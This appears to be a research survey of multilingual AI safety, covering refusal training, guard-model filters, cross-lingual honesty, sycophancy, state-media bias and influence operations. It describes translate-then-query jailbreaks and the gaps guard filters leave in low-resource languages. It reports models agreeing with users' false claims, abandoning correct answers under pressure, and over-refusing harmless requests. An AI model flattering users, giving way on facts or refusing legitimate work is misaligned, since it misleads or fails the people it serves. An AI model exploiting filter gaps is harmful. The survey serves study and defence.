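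Yoon and colleagues conclude that, for a given gain in safety, models consistently lose more helpfulness in other languages than in English. The results for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 support this. Training made both models safer by similar amounts in every language but reduced their helpfulness more outside English. Llama 3.3 showed smaller differences. In many cases, a language other than English had both the smaller gain in safety and the larger loss of helpfulness.

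The results for Qwen3 contradict this conclusion. The harm from its safety training was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. The researchers' explanation is that the safety training hardly takes effect in those last three languages, so it can't do much harm there either. This seems right, and a controlled experiment supports it. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 base model on the same data, except that 20,000 examples were English safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. The harm was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages.

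The experiment, which does not rely on removing a refusal direction, confirms that safety training can make a model less helpful. English speakers lost the most helpfulness, however, so it does not confirm that speakers of other languages lose more. When all the safety data are in English, both the protection and the loss of helpfulness seem to occur mainly in English. A developer who extends refusals to Thai should expect some loss of helpfulness in Thai as well, and the results for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 suggest that this loss could be larger than the one in English.

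Refusals account for only part of this loss, although they explained most of it on the test set closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. On the other two sets, the model with refusal training refused hardly more often than its counterpart, but its answers contained fewer practical details or covered less of the question. A count of over-refusals, such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, would not measure this drop in the quality of answers.

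### What reliable refusals would require

Nobody can train on every language, so a reliable method has to work in languages that its developers left out. Self-distillation did so for Llama 3 in all six unseen languages. Miao and colleagues left out one language at a time when training Gemma 2, and the average MultiJail rate in the omitted languages fell from 10.1% to 3.9%, though in Bengali only from 13.0% to 7.3%. These results are encouraging, but the languages tested, such as Swahili, Javanese and Nepali, have millions of speakers and a fair amount of text. None of the three methods was tested on a language such as Hmong or Guarani.

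Showing that refusals are reliable in so many languages would take far more testing than any of these studies did. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 harmful requests in a language, its true rate of harmful answers could still be about 1%. To establish a rate below 1% in each of the 78 low-resource languages that Migone tested, a developer would have to send more than 23,000 harmful requests and get no harmful answers, and send a similar number of harmless requests to rule out over-refusal.

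The tests also have to use harms that were not in the training data. Qin and colleagues trained on one set of requests and tested on two others, which is better than reusing the same source, but researchers had written or collected those requests in English. It is unknown whether refusals learned this way extend to a fraud based on *jeonse*. Aakanksha and colleagues got good results on local harms, but they had training examples in every language they tested.

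Methods that copy a model's English behaviour can make it only about as safe in other languages as it is in English. That suits Llama and Gemma, but it would do little for Grok or DeepSeek, whose models usually did worst in English. It might even make them less safe in Bengali.

The three methods have been tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the RefusEU results show that extrapolating from that size is risky. A developer who had tried the four mixes on the 8B model would have rejected the balanced one, which was by far the best for the 70B model.

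There is some evidence that developers can make refusals consistent in practice. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as released. It gave harmful answers to at most 1.9% of requests in each of the 12 languages. In Latvian the figure was 1.6%, compared with 34.6% for the original Llama 3.1 8B. The model nearly always refused with the same English sentence, even when the request was in German or Slovenian. An English refusal stops an attacker as effectively as a Slovenian one would, but a Slovenian speaker who doesn't read English wouldn't learn why the model had refused or where else to look for help.

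## Whether filters outside the model close the gap

A developer whose model answers harmful requests in Zulu can add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The guard can check the request before it reaches the model, the answer before it reaches the user, or both. If it labels either unsafe, the service withholds the answer. One guard can serve several models, and the developer can update it without retraining any of them. But the guard has to recognise harmful text in Zulu, and most guards are trained to do this on English data.

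### Two ways to read another language

Most multilingual guards classify a text in its original language. To train one, researchers take English requests and answers that already have safety labels, translate them by machine, copy each label to the translation, and tune a language model to reproduce the labels. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used 1.91 million examples, 1.47 million of them machine translations and the rest real conversations between people and chatbots.

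The alternative is to machine-translate each incoming text into English, label the translation with an English classifier, and apply that label to the original. This needs no multilingual training data.

Translation errors matter in both designs. In training, a few garbled examples among a million may do little harm. Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations and found no consistent improvement, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Singaporean guard, LionGuard 2, that got worse when its training data included naive translations. If the program translates each text as it arrives, one wrong word can let a request through. A filter that turned "drugs" into "medicine", as one of MultiJail's Bengali translations did, would pass a request that the model might understand correctly.

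### Languages claimed and languages tested

Researchers usually compare guards by F1 score. It combines precision, the share of the guard's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The maximum score is 100 when precision and recall are percentages. The score depends on the share of harmful texts in the test as well as on the guard. A guard that flags everything scores 67 if half of the texts are harmful and 95 if nine in ten are.

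PolyGuard covers 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Thai and 11 European ones. None is African or low-resource by web share. On PolyGuard's own test set, its best version scored 87.1 for requests and 74.1 for answers, while Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0 and 65.7. The Llama Guard family covers eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025).

PolyGuard did less well on some other tests. On XSafety it scored 72.1 in English but 35.3 in the other languages. On MultiJail it scored 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages, despite having no safety training in Swahili, Bengali or Javanese. High scores are easy to get on MultiJail, though, because almost all its requests are harmful. If 14% are harmless, as Zhang and colleagues' judge found for the English originals, a guard that flagged every request would score 92. Among commercial filters on the same test, OpenAI's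 moderation service fell from 83 in English to 67 in the other languages, while Google's fell only from 83 to 81.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) claims that the Qwen3Guard filter supports 119 languages and dialects. Nearly half of its training data is in Chinese or English, and the developers translated material into 15 other languages. In most of the rest, the filter apparently relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned in pretraining. The report gives scores for requests in 40 languages and for answers in 17, so about two thirds of the claimed languages have no score.

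The guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose one). The table gives the developers' F1 scores for the largest version and two rivals on requests from RTP-LX.

| Guard model | Requests, English | Requests, 30 less prominent languages | Answers, English | Answers, eight less prominent languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 65.4 |
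| PolyGuard | 91.2 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 92.1 | 83.9 | 78.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 74.8 | 43.9 | 78.9 | 77.3 |

For requests, the gap between English and the 30 other languages is 8 points on the strict setting and 31 on the loose one. The developers' headline averages use whichever setting scored higher on each test, but an operator has to choose in advance, and the better setting varies from test to test. On one English test the strict setting scored 91.4 and the loose one 76.0, while on another the strict setting scored 68.8 and the loose one 81.3.

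Other developers also rely on transfer from well-resourced languages or on translated data. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard intended for 100 languages but trained on 13 high-resource ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard that covers 46 languages, including Zulu, Hausa, Somali and four other African languages, and uses training examples translated from English.

### The evidence for translating first

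Lemofouet and colleagues report that translating text into English before classifying it always beats multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages, but the study they cite, *Translate, then Detect* (Bell and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim. It used human-written posts and comments in 17 languages, which people had labelled for toxicity. For each language, it compared the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text.

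Translating text before classifying it worked better than classifying it directly in 13 of 16 languages when the direct classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, as is usual for low-resource languages. When the direct classifier had been trained on the same kind of text, translating first worked better in only three of seven languages. Choosing the best of many combinations favours translation, but translating first still worked better in 12 of 16 languages when the researchers used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation.

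The claim about low-resource languages may come from a separate comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers asked to judge the texts. Translating the texts and then using a conventional classifier did better than Llama in six of seven low-resource languages, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small general model, not a multilingual guard. In a comparison of fixed classifiers, translation helped more in languages with more text and better translation programs, so Bell and colleagues warn that the method could widen the gap between well-served and badly served languages.

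In every language, extra training in translation made a language model refuse fewer requests to translate toxic texts, but accuracy improved mostly in high-resource languages.

The study tested toxic posts, not requests for harmful help, so it doesn't measure how well this design would stop a translate-then-query attack. It might do rather well, because the attacker's request started in English and translating it back should recover something close to the original, which an English classifier is trained to recognise. It wouldn't have that advantage with a request originally written in Amharic, with local idioms.

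### Tests in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models on material from Africa. For an earlier Google project, 155 experts in six countries, among them health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written 8,091 queries on sensitive subjects. *UbuntuGuard* used a subset of the English queries. For each one, GPT-5, not the experts, wrote five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, and the guard had to tell the one that followed the rules from the one that broke them.

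Google Translate produced versions in 11 African languages. The researchers dropped Tumbuka, whose translations were almost worthless by their automatic measure. They also discarded poor translations in the other ten languages, which left 2,307 test items. The table gives the guards' F1 scores.

| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in the African language |
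|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

The last three guards use whatever rules an operator supplies. The other five have fixed lists of harms, so they can miss a broken rule because it isn't on their list. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of how well they do what their developers built them to do. The fixed lists also make PolyGuard's stability less impressive. If half of the conversations broke the rules, as the design implies, flagging every conversation would score 67, and PolyGuard always scored below that.

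Abdullahi and colleagues call the last column "full localization", but the English column has the same African subject matter. The best guards handled that material almost perfectly in English, so their losses come from the change of language or from bad translation. This weakens Gaikwad's use of the result as evidence about local harms. The result is still strong evidence that guards do badly in African languages, though a single native speaker checked 20 items in each of only four languages.

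Operators could avoid some of the loss by leaving the rules in English. Eleven of the 15 models did better that way, including the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which lost 43 points when the rules and the text being checked were both in an African language. The smaller version coped better with these languages than the larger one, although Abdullahi and colleagues argue that larger models cope better.

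A more recent test had more human checking. For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) paid native speakers of ten African languages to label requests as safe or unsafe and review the translations. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 or less on a form of F1 that counts both labels, where random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while other guards more often flagged harmless ones.

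General-purpose models did better than the specialised guards, and a model with nine billion parameters and extra pretraining in African languages scored 90.6. Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with 270 million parameters that was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B. The smaller guard would need little compute to run, but ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1, so it is easy to match.

### Why most alarms are false

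A filter can do well on a test and still raise mostly false alarms in use, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. A filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones raises 90 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about one alarm in 23 is correct. The same filter would have an F1 of 94 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but an F1 of 8 on the traffic described here.

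Suppose that in another language the filter catches 60% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With the same mix of requests, it raises 60 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about one alarm in 168 is correct. It misses 40 harmful requests instead of 10, and five times as many people with harmless questions get no answer, just as if the model had refused them. Its F1 on the balanced test would be 71, which is typical of the better guards in African languages.

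An overall average could hide this. If 5% of requests are in the weaker language, the rate of false flags across the whole service rises only from 2% to 2.4%. Changing the filter's threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and a looser one does the reverse.

Both kinds of error can be worst in the same language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, including two multilingual guards, in 11 languages, using pairs of hateful and harmless texts that share the same words. One system both flagged too much and missed too much in the same language. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the pairs less well than an individual native speaker. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed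 near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

### A second chance on the answer

Translation introduces errors into guards, and their definition of harm comes from English data, but an operator can check the answer as well as the request. If the request check misses a harmful question, the answer check may still catch the reply. Suppose that, in the weaker language above, the answer check has the same error rates as the request check and the two make mistakes independently. Together they would catch 84% of harmful exchanges instead of 60%, but they would also wrongly block 19% of harmless ones, raising the number of false alarms from 9,990 to 18,981.

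The two checks' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both checks depend on how well the guard handles the same language. If the checks tend to err on the same exchanges, the second catches fewer of the harmful ones the first missed and adds fewer false alarms.

An operator could instead check only the answer. A harmless question that sounds dangerous should get a harmless reply, which a good answer check would let through. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* notes that test sets disagree more about which requests are unsafe than about which answers are. Qwen3Guard's scores for answers varied little between English and the other languages tested. However, the tests covered only PolyGuard's 17 languages, and nobody has shown the same for Zulu or Hmong.

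Waiting for a complete answer before checking it delays the user, so the Qwen developers made a version of their filter that checks each token as the model writes it. Its first flag fell in the right sentence in nearly 86% of a set of unsafe or controversial answers. On requests, the smallest version matched its ordinary counterpart in English but scored 61.5 against 72.2 in the 30 less prominent languages.

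Even mediocre filters can stop many harmful answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 harmful requests in the weaker language and one of 100 in English. Two independent filters that each catch 60% of harmful answers in the weaker language would let about 11 of the 70 through, a cut of 84%. An attacker would still succeed with about one translated request in nine, but almost never in English if each filter catches 90% of harmful answers there.

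## Whether models are equally honest in every language

Refusals and filters deal with harmful requests, but most questions deserve an answer, which should be as honest in Swahili as in English. A model may instead give a true answer in English and a false one in Swahili. If it doesn't know the answer, it may admit this in one language and guess in the other. It may also correct a user's false claim in English but agree with it in Swahili, which is sycophancy. Many researchers measure cross-lingual consistency, or whether a model gives the same answer in every language, rather than honesty. A model can score well on this measure by giving the same false answer in every language.

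### The same answer and the true answer

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions in English and 60 of the same questions in Swahili. It got only 20 wrong in English, so at least 40, and possibly all 60, of the questions it got right in Swahili are ones it also got right in English.

| Questions | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 40 | 60 |
| Right only in English | 40 | 20 |
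| Right only in Swahili | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong in both languages | 0 | 20 |

If the model's correct answers in the two languages overlap as little as possible, it gives the same answer to 40 questions. If they overlap as much as possible, it gives the same answer to at least 60, and to 80 if it also makes the same mistakes in both languages. One model can therefore be twice as consistent as another with the same accuracy.

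Sometimes a model's answers should differ between languages. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of whether to leave a tip after a restaurant meal, where they expect a yes in English and a no in Japanese. Questions about local law are similar. But a user's language doesn't reliably show where they are. An English speaker visiting Tokyo needs the Japanese answer, and Spanish speakers live under some twenty legal systems. If a model doesn't know where the user is, to be honest in any language it should make clear which country's rules it is describing.

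### Measuring consistency with RankC

An earlier measure counted the questions a model got right in both languages as a share of those it got right in at least one. In the example above, that share lies between 40% and 75%. The measure ignores matching errors and is bound to be low if the model is much less accurate in one of the languages. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposes RankC, a measure designed to be independent of accuracy, which compares how a model ranks a fixed list of possible answers in two languages.

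For each question, the model ranks *N* candidate answers by probability in each language. P@*j* is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. The question's score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*<sub>N</sub> × P@*N*

The weights add up to 1, and each is about 37% of the one before, so the top answers count most. RankC is the average score over all questions.

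The paper gives the example of a question about the original language of *The Godfather*. In English, the model ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. In Spanish, it still ranks Italian first but puts Russian ahead of English.

| Top candidates compared | Share in common | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 3/3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

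The score is 0.88 out of 1, although the model's first answer is wrong in both languages.

RankC scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random rankings would score about 16% on average with ten candidates and 38% with four, so results from tests with different numbers of candidates aren't comparable. With ten candidates, a model whose first answers always matched across two languages would score at least 79%, because a shared first answer also counts when the top two, top three and so on are compared. Qi and colleagues treat 63% as high because that is roughly the weight of the first answer with ten candidates, but a model with that score could give the same first answer to anywhere between about 41% and 80% of the questions.

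Consistency between languages was low in the 2023 results. On nearly 6,800 facts in 17 languages, the average RankC was 25% for BLOOM-3b, an open model with three billion parameters, and 32% for two other models. BLOOM-3b therefore gave the same first answer in two languages to at most about a third of the questions. A BLOOM model five times as large as the smallest in the main comparison was more accurate, at 26% compared with 21%, but its consistency was only two points higher. Consistency was highest between languages that share many word fragments, such as English and Spanish.

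A falsehood can also spread more easily between languages in which a model's answers are consistent. The researchers altered BLOOM-3b so that in English it favoured Microsoft over Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. For one wording of the question, Apple's share of the probability given to the two answers fell from 93% to 37% in English and from 93% to 34% in Spanish, which had a high RankC with English. In Greek, which had a low RankC with English, it fell only from 99% to 97%. This was a small case study, but it suggests that a developer who corrects an error in English may not have corrected it in Greek.

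RankC is still used. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) adopts it and states that it does not consider whether the answers are true. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) gives the same formula. RankC can't score free text because it needs a fixed list of candidate answers. The 2026 evaluation by Qi and colleagues instead measures how similar two free-text answers are in meaning, using software that converts each answer into a list of numbers. They acknowledge that this is only a proxy. Two answers that differ in a single date could count as nearly identical even though one is false.

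### Training a model to be consistent

The same evaluation compared several ways of making models more consistent, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Direct consistency optimisation was the most reliable. It trains a model to rank the candidate answers in the same order in every language, without labelling any of them as correct. Training on all available languages together raised RankC by 7 to 20 points on three tests. Accuracy also rose, by 1 to 20 points, presumably because bringing the model's weaker languages into line with its stronger ones corrected more answers than it made wrong.

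One method picks an answer by a vote across languages and trains the model towards it. The chosen answers were correct only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and test, so agreement between languages was weak evidence of truth. Another method trains the model to match its English answer in other languages. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 on factual questions by 13 points when the researchers trained on English and one other language at a time, but lowered it by 11 to 13 points on two multiple-choice tests.

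The worst case came from a method that adjusts a model's activations instead of training it. The researchers fitted the method to factual questions, then applied it to Aya on a four-option test. RankC rose by 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Aya had begun to pick the same letter for nearly every question, so its answers were highly consistent but no longer informative.

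Even the best method made models more consistent across languages mainly on the kind of question used in training. Training on factual completions hardly improved consistency on the multiple-choice knowledge test, whereas models trained on commonsense questions, which were also multiple-choice, scored 4 to 7 RankC points higher on that test. A developer therefore can't expect training on a few thousand trivia questions to make medical advice consistent.

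The researchers also checked whether consistency training erased answers that should differ between languages, such as the one on tipping. They found no systematic loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions about local customs. On open questions about everyday life in different countries, losses were more frequent outside English, and the largest was about four points. The risk seems modest in these models, although an answer to an open question counted as right only if it matched one on a prepared list.

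### Admitting uncertainty

A model that knows less in Swahili than in English could still be equally honest in both, if it expressed less confidence in the language where it made more errors. Researchers call a model calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English and 60 in Swahili, but says it is 80% sure of every answer. It is calibrated in English and overconfident by 20 percentage points in Swahili, and users can't tell from its stated confidence that its Swahili answers are less reliable.

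A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, when it doesn't know. If it abstained in Swahili on 30 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong and on 5 of the 60 it would have got right, it would answer 65 questions, 55 of them correctly. That is about 85%, higher than its English rate. Swahili speakers would get fewer answers but could trust each one more.

RankC can't measure this difference because it uses only the order of the candidates. A model that gives its first answer a 99% probability and one that gives it 30% can rank the candidates in the same order.

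### Agreeing with the user

There is much less evidence on sycophancy across languages than on refusals. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest test, which covers six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages and on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. It uses 150 prompts for each topic in each language, or 1.13 million tests across the six models.

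Each prompt expresses an opinion and invites agreement. In one, the user has started eating only meat and asks whether plants aren't mostly toxic anyway. The researchers supply two replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines, rather than having the model write its own. They then calculate the probability the model assigns to each reply, averaged over its tokens. If the agreeing reply is more probable, the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt.

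The study groups languages by how well they are represented, according to existing classifications. The high-resource group has 19 languages, and the low-resource group has 14, including Hindi and Persian. The study calls another five (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia) "zero-shot", meaning they are virtually absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot | Rise from high-resource to zero-shot |
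|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 11.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 13.1 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 18.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.2 points |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 36.4 points |

Sarvam-M's developers built it to handle Indian languages well, and it did slightly better in the low-resource group, mostly Indian languages, than in the high-resource one. Evidently, training aimed at particular languages can remove the gap. The rise in the zero-shot group was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Qwen's was 19.8 points on the most dangerous topics and 18.2 on neutral ones.

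Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training breaks down in these languages. They used ready-made replies so that a model's bad grammar in Khmer couldn't affect the result, but poor comprehension still could. A model that understood neither reply might choose the agreeing one about half the time. In the zero-shot languages, four of the six models were within about seven points of 50%. Much of the rise could therefore come from models failing to tell the replies apart rather than from a stronger tendency to agree. That would also explain why the topic made so little difference.

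Some results are harder to explain this way. In languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models favoured the agreeing reply on more than 70% of the most dangerous prompts. But the agreeing replies in the paper's examples repeat many of the user's words, and language models tend to assign higher probabilities to repeated words. A fairer comparison would use replies that repeat the prompt equally.

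The study attributes the breakdown largely to the way models split text into tokens, because sycophancy in the general-purpose models was higher in languages that need many tokens per word. It counts any text between two spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, so their tokens-per-word counts are inflated. These languages also have little training data, which could cause the sycophancy by itself. The paper's claim to have causal evidence is therefore too strong.

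The paper also reports that language family and script explain much of the variation that the three resource groups don't. But it sorts only 38 languages into ten families and 18 scripts. With so many categories for so few languages, the share of variation explained would rise considerably even if neither family nor script mattered.

### Knowing the answer and giving it up

A model that agrees with a falsehood in Japanese may be deferring to the user despite having the correct information, or it may lack that information. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these cases by first asking a question neutrally and then objecting to the answer without suggesting another. They simply told the model that it was wrong, claimed that most people disagreed, or appealed to its sympathy. They tested three models on 200 multiple-choice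 questions in six languages, none of them low-resource. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models abandoned on the 100 questions about common misconceptions.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |

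Qwen was both most accurate and most sycophantic in English, the reverse of what one would expect if sycophancy came from poor command of a language. On the other 100 questions, which covered academic subjects, its rate of sycophancy was again highest in English (63%) and lowest in Japanese (25%). One possible reason is that preference training, which is widely blamed for sycophancy, uses mostly English examples. Sycophancy may be partly a product of this training and, like refusal, carry over imperfectly to other languages. The experiment didn't test this.

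When the models changed a wrong answer under pressure, they switched to the correct one 40% to 45% of the time, so changing an answer isn't always a fault. Pokharel and Agrawal call it "honest uncertainty" when a model keeps a wrong answer, but their test doesn't show whether the model was uncertain or confidently wrong.

They also tried instructions that might help. Telling a model to translate the question into English, reason in English and answer in the original language cut the rate at which it abandoned correct answers by 16 to 34 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped nearly as much. A plain instruction to put accuracy before agreement helped Qwen and GPT-5.4 mini, but it did not help Llama on the misconception questions. The two reasoning instructions also made the models change fewer wrong answers, so part of the gain came from the models changing their answers less often,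 whether right or wrong.

When models respond to opinions instead of facts, the differences between languages are large but follow no simple order. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, asked three commercial models for their stance on 353 opinions from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in French, 11% in English and 2% in Portuguese. Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with 21% in Arabic and 3% in English, and mostly stayed neutral.

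It is less clear that this is sycophancy. The prompts attribute each opinion to a friend of the user, so a model that agrees isn't necessarily flattering the user. It may simply lean towards that view in Arabic. A better test would also present the opposite opinion and count how often a model agreed with both. The results do show that people who ask about the same opinion in different languages can get different verdicts.

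### Answers about governments

A model can also answer political questions differently in different languages because its training text differs between them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this in six connected studies, published in *Nature* as *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer couldn't remove the material just by blocking those sites.

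The researchers tested the effect of scripted news by further pretraining a Llama 2 model on it. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. This is the best evidence that the scripting matters, rather than only the language or the subject.

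Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from similar text. Waight and colleagues report that nine people compared answers to the same questions without knowing which language each came from, and rated the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The gap also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) quotes an example in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

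The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. In countries with less press freedom, models answered more favourably to the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference where the press was free. The original audits were from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since repeated them on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries, which would mean that press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

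Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may write more favourably about their governments for reasons unrelated to state influence. The Chinese experiments make state influence the more likely explanation for China, but nobody ran equivalent experiments for the other countries. The researchers found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots this way.

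These audits also measure favourability against a baseline of English answers, and a less favourable answer isn't necessarily more accurate. The Anti-Defamation League's comparison of chatbots in English and Persian came closer to testing honesty, because it found that some of the Persian answers contained factual errors about the war.

Political bias can appear without a change of language. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026. When asked for protest flyers and satirical poems, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about countries that don't. All the requests were in English, so the result isn't evidence of a difference between languages.

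Messing found something similar in DeepSeek V4 Pro, which strongly favoured China in both Chinese and English and used state media phrases in its English answers. Making its answers more consistent across the two languages would do little to make them more honest.

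## What influence operators use translation for

An influence operation is a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion. Its operators often write for people in another country, so they need translation even when no model refuses their requests. They could translate a refused request to get it answered, as in a translate-then-query attack. They could also translate finished propaganda into the audience's language, remove signs of where its author comes from, or publish in languages that social media platforms moderate less. The evidence is much stronger for some of these four uses than for others.

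Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which can read their customers' prompts and the models' answers, see what language each is in, and search the web for posts with the same wording. But they can't see what operators do with other companies' models, and they publish only selected cases. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has found. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-point scale from the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation. Category 1 activity stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own accounts, while Category 4 activity has reached mainstream media.

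### Propaganda in the audience's language

By 2024, the Russian network Doppelganger was using AI to translate articles from Russian into English and French, according to LAist. The table shows five campaigns from three of OpenAI's 2026 reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February) covers an attempt to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August) covers the promotion of the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel.

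| Campaign | Language of the prompts | Language of the output | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybar | Mostly Russian | Mainly Russian, English and Spanish | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
| Against Takaichi | Not stated | Japanese, Chinese and English, apparently without ChatGPT | At most 108 views for a meme on one site and four for a video |
| Against US data centres | Simplified Chinese | English and Chinese | Little or no engagement |
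| Against US technology policy and tariffs | Simplified Chinese | English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese | Little or no engagement |
| Burke Institute | Russian | Mostly English, some German | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most Telegram channels |

In four of the five campaigns, the operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian or Chinese and often asked for text in another language. They presumably used these languages because they spoke them, since both would be poor choices for getting round refusals. GPT-4 rarely gave harmful answers in Mandarin even in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave fewer harmful answers in Russian than in English.

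Many of them asked in Russian for a comment in English, which the model composed directly rather than translating a finished text. Others started from a finished text. In a campaign that OpenAI also described in February, Russian-speaking users defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They had ChatGPT translate articles from Russian into Argentinian Spanish, and regional news sites in Argentina apparently published a few of the operation's articles.

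The same people used translation to run the operation. One asked ChatGPT to translate instructions for a colleague in Pakistan into English, including how many posts to publish each day. The main Rybar user had it translate a list of services for potential clients, and one Burke operator repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts on foreign-language Telegram channels. This work leaves no public trace, so only the model's provider is likely to see it.

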